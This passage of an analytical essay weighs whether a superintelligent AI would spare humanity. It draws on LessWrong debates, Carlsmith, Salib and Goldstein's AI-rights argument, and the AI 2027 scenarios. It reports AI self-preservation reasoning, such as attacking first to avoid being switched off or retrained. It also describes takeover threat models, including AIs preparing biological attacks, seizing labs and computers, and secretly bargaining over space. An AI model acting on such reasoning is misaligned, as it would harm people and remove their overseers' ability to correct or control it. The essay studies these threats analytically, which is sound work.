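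|---|---|---|
| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 800 gigawatts | 2 parts in a million billion |
| All the energy people use today | about 20,000 gigawatts | 5 parts in a hundred thousand billion |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 170 million gigawatts | 4.5 parts in ten billion |

An AI that gave human wishes a billionth of the weight it gave everything else would leave us our daylight, but one that gave them only a trillionth would not. The second AI could still feed everyone hundreds of times over, perhaps in compact artificial habitats, while it used the planet for something else. An AI could therefore care enough to keep people alive but not enough to leave them a territory of their own.

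Yudkowsky argues that if anyone knew how to make an AI care about people, we would be safe even if the solar system were small, because 800 gigawatts is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. He is right that abundance can't replace concern, but it does reduce how much an AI needs to care about us. That matters if training on human writing unintentionally leaves an AI with faint traces of human values.

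The same accident could also leave an AI with traces of worse values. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked in the discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in having power over others. He thought he might prefer an AI that just killed everyone. Christiano replied that he had already acknowledged this danger and was answering only the claim that an AI would be indifferent. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves the hopeful conclusion much weaker, because an AI with a faint interest in us could do us more harm than one with none.

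### Caution

Even an AI that cared nothing for humans might leave them alone if attacking them were risky. Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong commenter, compared the AI to the United States, which could easily occupy Costa Rica but would lose more than it gained. On this view, humans are safer because the Earth is worth so little to the AI. An AI that already controlled the rest of the Sun's output and wanted the Earth only for its sunlight would find an attack worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything were below about 1 in 2.2 billion.

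Barnett's opponents replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could release a disease, or machines the size of cells, that would kill everyone before anybody could respond. The AI would then lose almost nothing by attacking. Barnett's view depends on AI capabilities growing gradually, so that no system gets that far ahead of everyone else.

But tiny risks also count against sparing us. People left to themselves might build a second AI that could threaten the first, and the chance of that is surely more than 1 in 2.2 billion. If risks this small matter, the sunlight hardly affects the decision, and the AI has to compare the danger of attacking us with the danger of leaving us alone. The safest course might be to let people keep living on Earth but take control of their computers and laboratories, so humans would no longer govern the planet.

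An AI might also spare humans to protect its reputation. It could take millions of years to rule out other powerful AI systems in the region of space it could reach, and one it met later might not trust an AI that had killed its own makers. Another commenter objected that humans would be too weak to count as a party to any agreement. An AI could betray those who can't retaliate and still keep its word to those who can, so a powerful stranger might learn very little from how it treated us.

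### Respect for boundaries

An AI might leave humans alone because it wants what is good for them, or because it gains by doing so. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes another reason for restraint. Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith imagines people who also want to spend everything they own on paperclips, but who obey the law, trade honestly and leave their neighbours in peace. Most people would find them odd, but wouldn't think they needed to be stopped.

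Unlike Clippy, this group respects boundaries. It treats other people's lives and property as theirs, even when it could make better use of them by its own standards. Someone can have this value without sharing any of their neighbours' other aims. An AI could also share a human value without respecting boundaries. For example, a total utilitarian AI without this respect would value happiness, as many humans do, but it could have as much reason as Clippy to take human bodies apart, because they are an inefficient way to produce happiness.

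Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip-lovers become more powerful than everyone else put together, by entirely fair means. They turn nearly all the galaxies into paperclips, while everybody else keeps a territory that is huge by today's standards. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from being killed. For people who mainly want to live undisturbed on Earth, it would be close to a complete success. So humans could live beside a more powerful AI that held this value, even if they found its aims pointless. If the AI lacked this value, they would have to get its other values almost exactly right or be able to defend themselves.

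Respecting boundaries still requires deciding where they are. Nobody owns the Sun, so an AI could leave every house and field on Earth untouched yet put the planet in permanent shadow. A rule that protects people's territory would have to cover the light, air and orbit that make it habitable. Carlsmith accepts that such questions are hard, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory. He also thinks that serious harm, such as torture or genocide, can justify crossing a boundary. An AI that agreed might see our factory farms as a reason to intervene.

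Carlsmith admits that much of the practical benefit of tolerance comes from people having roughly equal power, since neighbours who could hurt each other avoid heavy losses by not fighting. A far stronger AI would not get this benefit, so it would have to value restraint for its own sake, as humans sometimes do. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens, and accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't slaughter them all to get out. But Yudkowsky thinks such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to creatures that evolved, and won't appear in AI systems by default. Carlsmith leaves that question open.

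### Trading with AI systems

People may not have to rely on an AI's goodwill as long as they still have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them. They are writing about systems that have different goals from ours and could do us great harm, but would still lose a lot in a war with us.

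Under present law an AI is a company's property, and the company can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. The AI therefore has reason to attack first, and so do the humans. In the article's example, each side gets 3,000 if they ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

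A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. A right not to be switched off would also fail, because it helps the AI only at humans' expense, and humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. Small trades, by contrast, benefit both sides. Humans might offer computing power in exchange for a new medicine, for example. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

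That result depends on distant trades counting almost as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains count for less, the parties just need more trades, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still better. The trade must also have no known end, because a side that knew which trade would be the last would have every reason to attack instead.

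Even when trade is worth more than war, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them freely. Giving up that advantage would show the offer was sincere.

They support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side replace the other with cheap machines.

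### Whether human work would keep its value

Salib and Goldstein answer this worry with the economic principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but she saves money by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that was better than us at everything might similarly pay people to look after its computers while it did something more valuable.

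Yudkowsky had already replied to this argument. The principle shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that trading with someone is more profitable than taking the land or energy that keeps them alive. When tractors and cars arrived, horses could still pull things, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

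Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI limited by energy will do better by seizing the world's power supply and letting humans starve. If it is short of computer chips instead, trade can continue, because people don't need chips to survive. The disagreement is therefore largely about what will be scarce. Chips may well be the limit for some years, but they are made from energy and matter, and an AI with its own factories could turn more of both into chips. It would then compete with us for the resources we need to live.

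The article proposes several ways to keep human leverage for longer. The law could forbid AI systems to improve or copy themselves without permission, or to keep secrets from inspectors, and could confiscate the property of those that disobeyed. People could also build a "dead hand" that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. Losing that production would hurt the AI much more than us, since most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips. But the threat would no longer deter the AI once it had factories the dead hand couldn't reach.

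Salib and Goldstein concede that no cooperation is possible with an AI that can win a war without losing anything and has no use for human work. Property rights might even help an AI reach that point, so humans who would have had some chance in an early war could instead face a later one they were certain to lose. They reply that without rights the early war would almost certainly happen, so a delay is still an improvement. Their reply holds only if their model is right about how likely the early war is.

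### The settlement in AI 2027

Humans could also have leverage if a powerful AI were on their side. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project written as a story, includes an ending in which the United States slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI has its own goals, but it is less capable and has fewer computers. The United States gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Humans are safe in this ending because the strongest AI works for some of them, not because an AI agrees to spare humanity, as the deal is sometimes described. AI 2027 states that this ending is not a recommendation.

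The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story to make the dangerous side harder to defeat. Two AI systems with their own goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, gain influence over weapons in several countries and prepare biological attacks. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they approach Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States, and offer to leave the Earth alone. In the settlement, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

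Here the small value of the Earth does help humans. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the planet and give up almost nothing by leaving it to humans. In return, they avoid a war they would probably lose, exchanging a 10 per cent chance of everything for a secure three-quarters of nearly everything. Yudkowsky's billionaire, who won't give away $77, would similarly be glad to pay it to settle a dangerous lawsuit. The calculation would be much the same if the AIs wanted every atom of the Earth.

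Everyone else loses a lot in this bargain. The two systems would probably be defeated in a war, but threatening one gets them most of space because Elara-3 can't accept the deaths it would cause. Most national governments never learn that their AI advisers have divided up the universe. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* is a fictional scenario, so it shows how such a bargain might work but not how likely it is.

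### After humans have lost their leverage

In the story, the bargain lasts because the three AI systems jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Settlers might take a similar self-enforcing agreement to other stars, and the scenario describes in unusual detail what setting one up would require. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI, and inspectors hope that less than 5 per cent remains hidden. Even then, the designers are not entirely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended. If it doesn't, humans will have handed control to another party that is far stronger than they are and needs nothing from them.

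A balance between many AI systems might protect people without a single enforcer. If these systems owned property under the same laws as humans, each might defend the rule against robbing the weak, for fear of being robbed next. But the systems could also agree to protect one another's property and not ours. In the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers while the government took land from Native Americans.

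The strongest AI might also want a rule that protects older and weaker minds, because it could expect something stronger to replace it. In a comment on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a future AI explaining that it could not follow such a rule because, if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want one too. An AI that controlled its own replacement could also do without the rule by designing a successor with the same goals.

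All of these protections have to be in place while humans, or an AI loyal to them, can still refuse the deal. Before then, they would also have to find out whether the AI systems they depend on really respect boundaries, or whether the enforcer they built will do what they intended. Nobody can do this yet. Until somebody can, a promise to leave Earth to humans gives them the most security while they can still impose serious consequences for breaking it.
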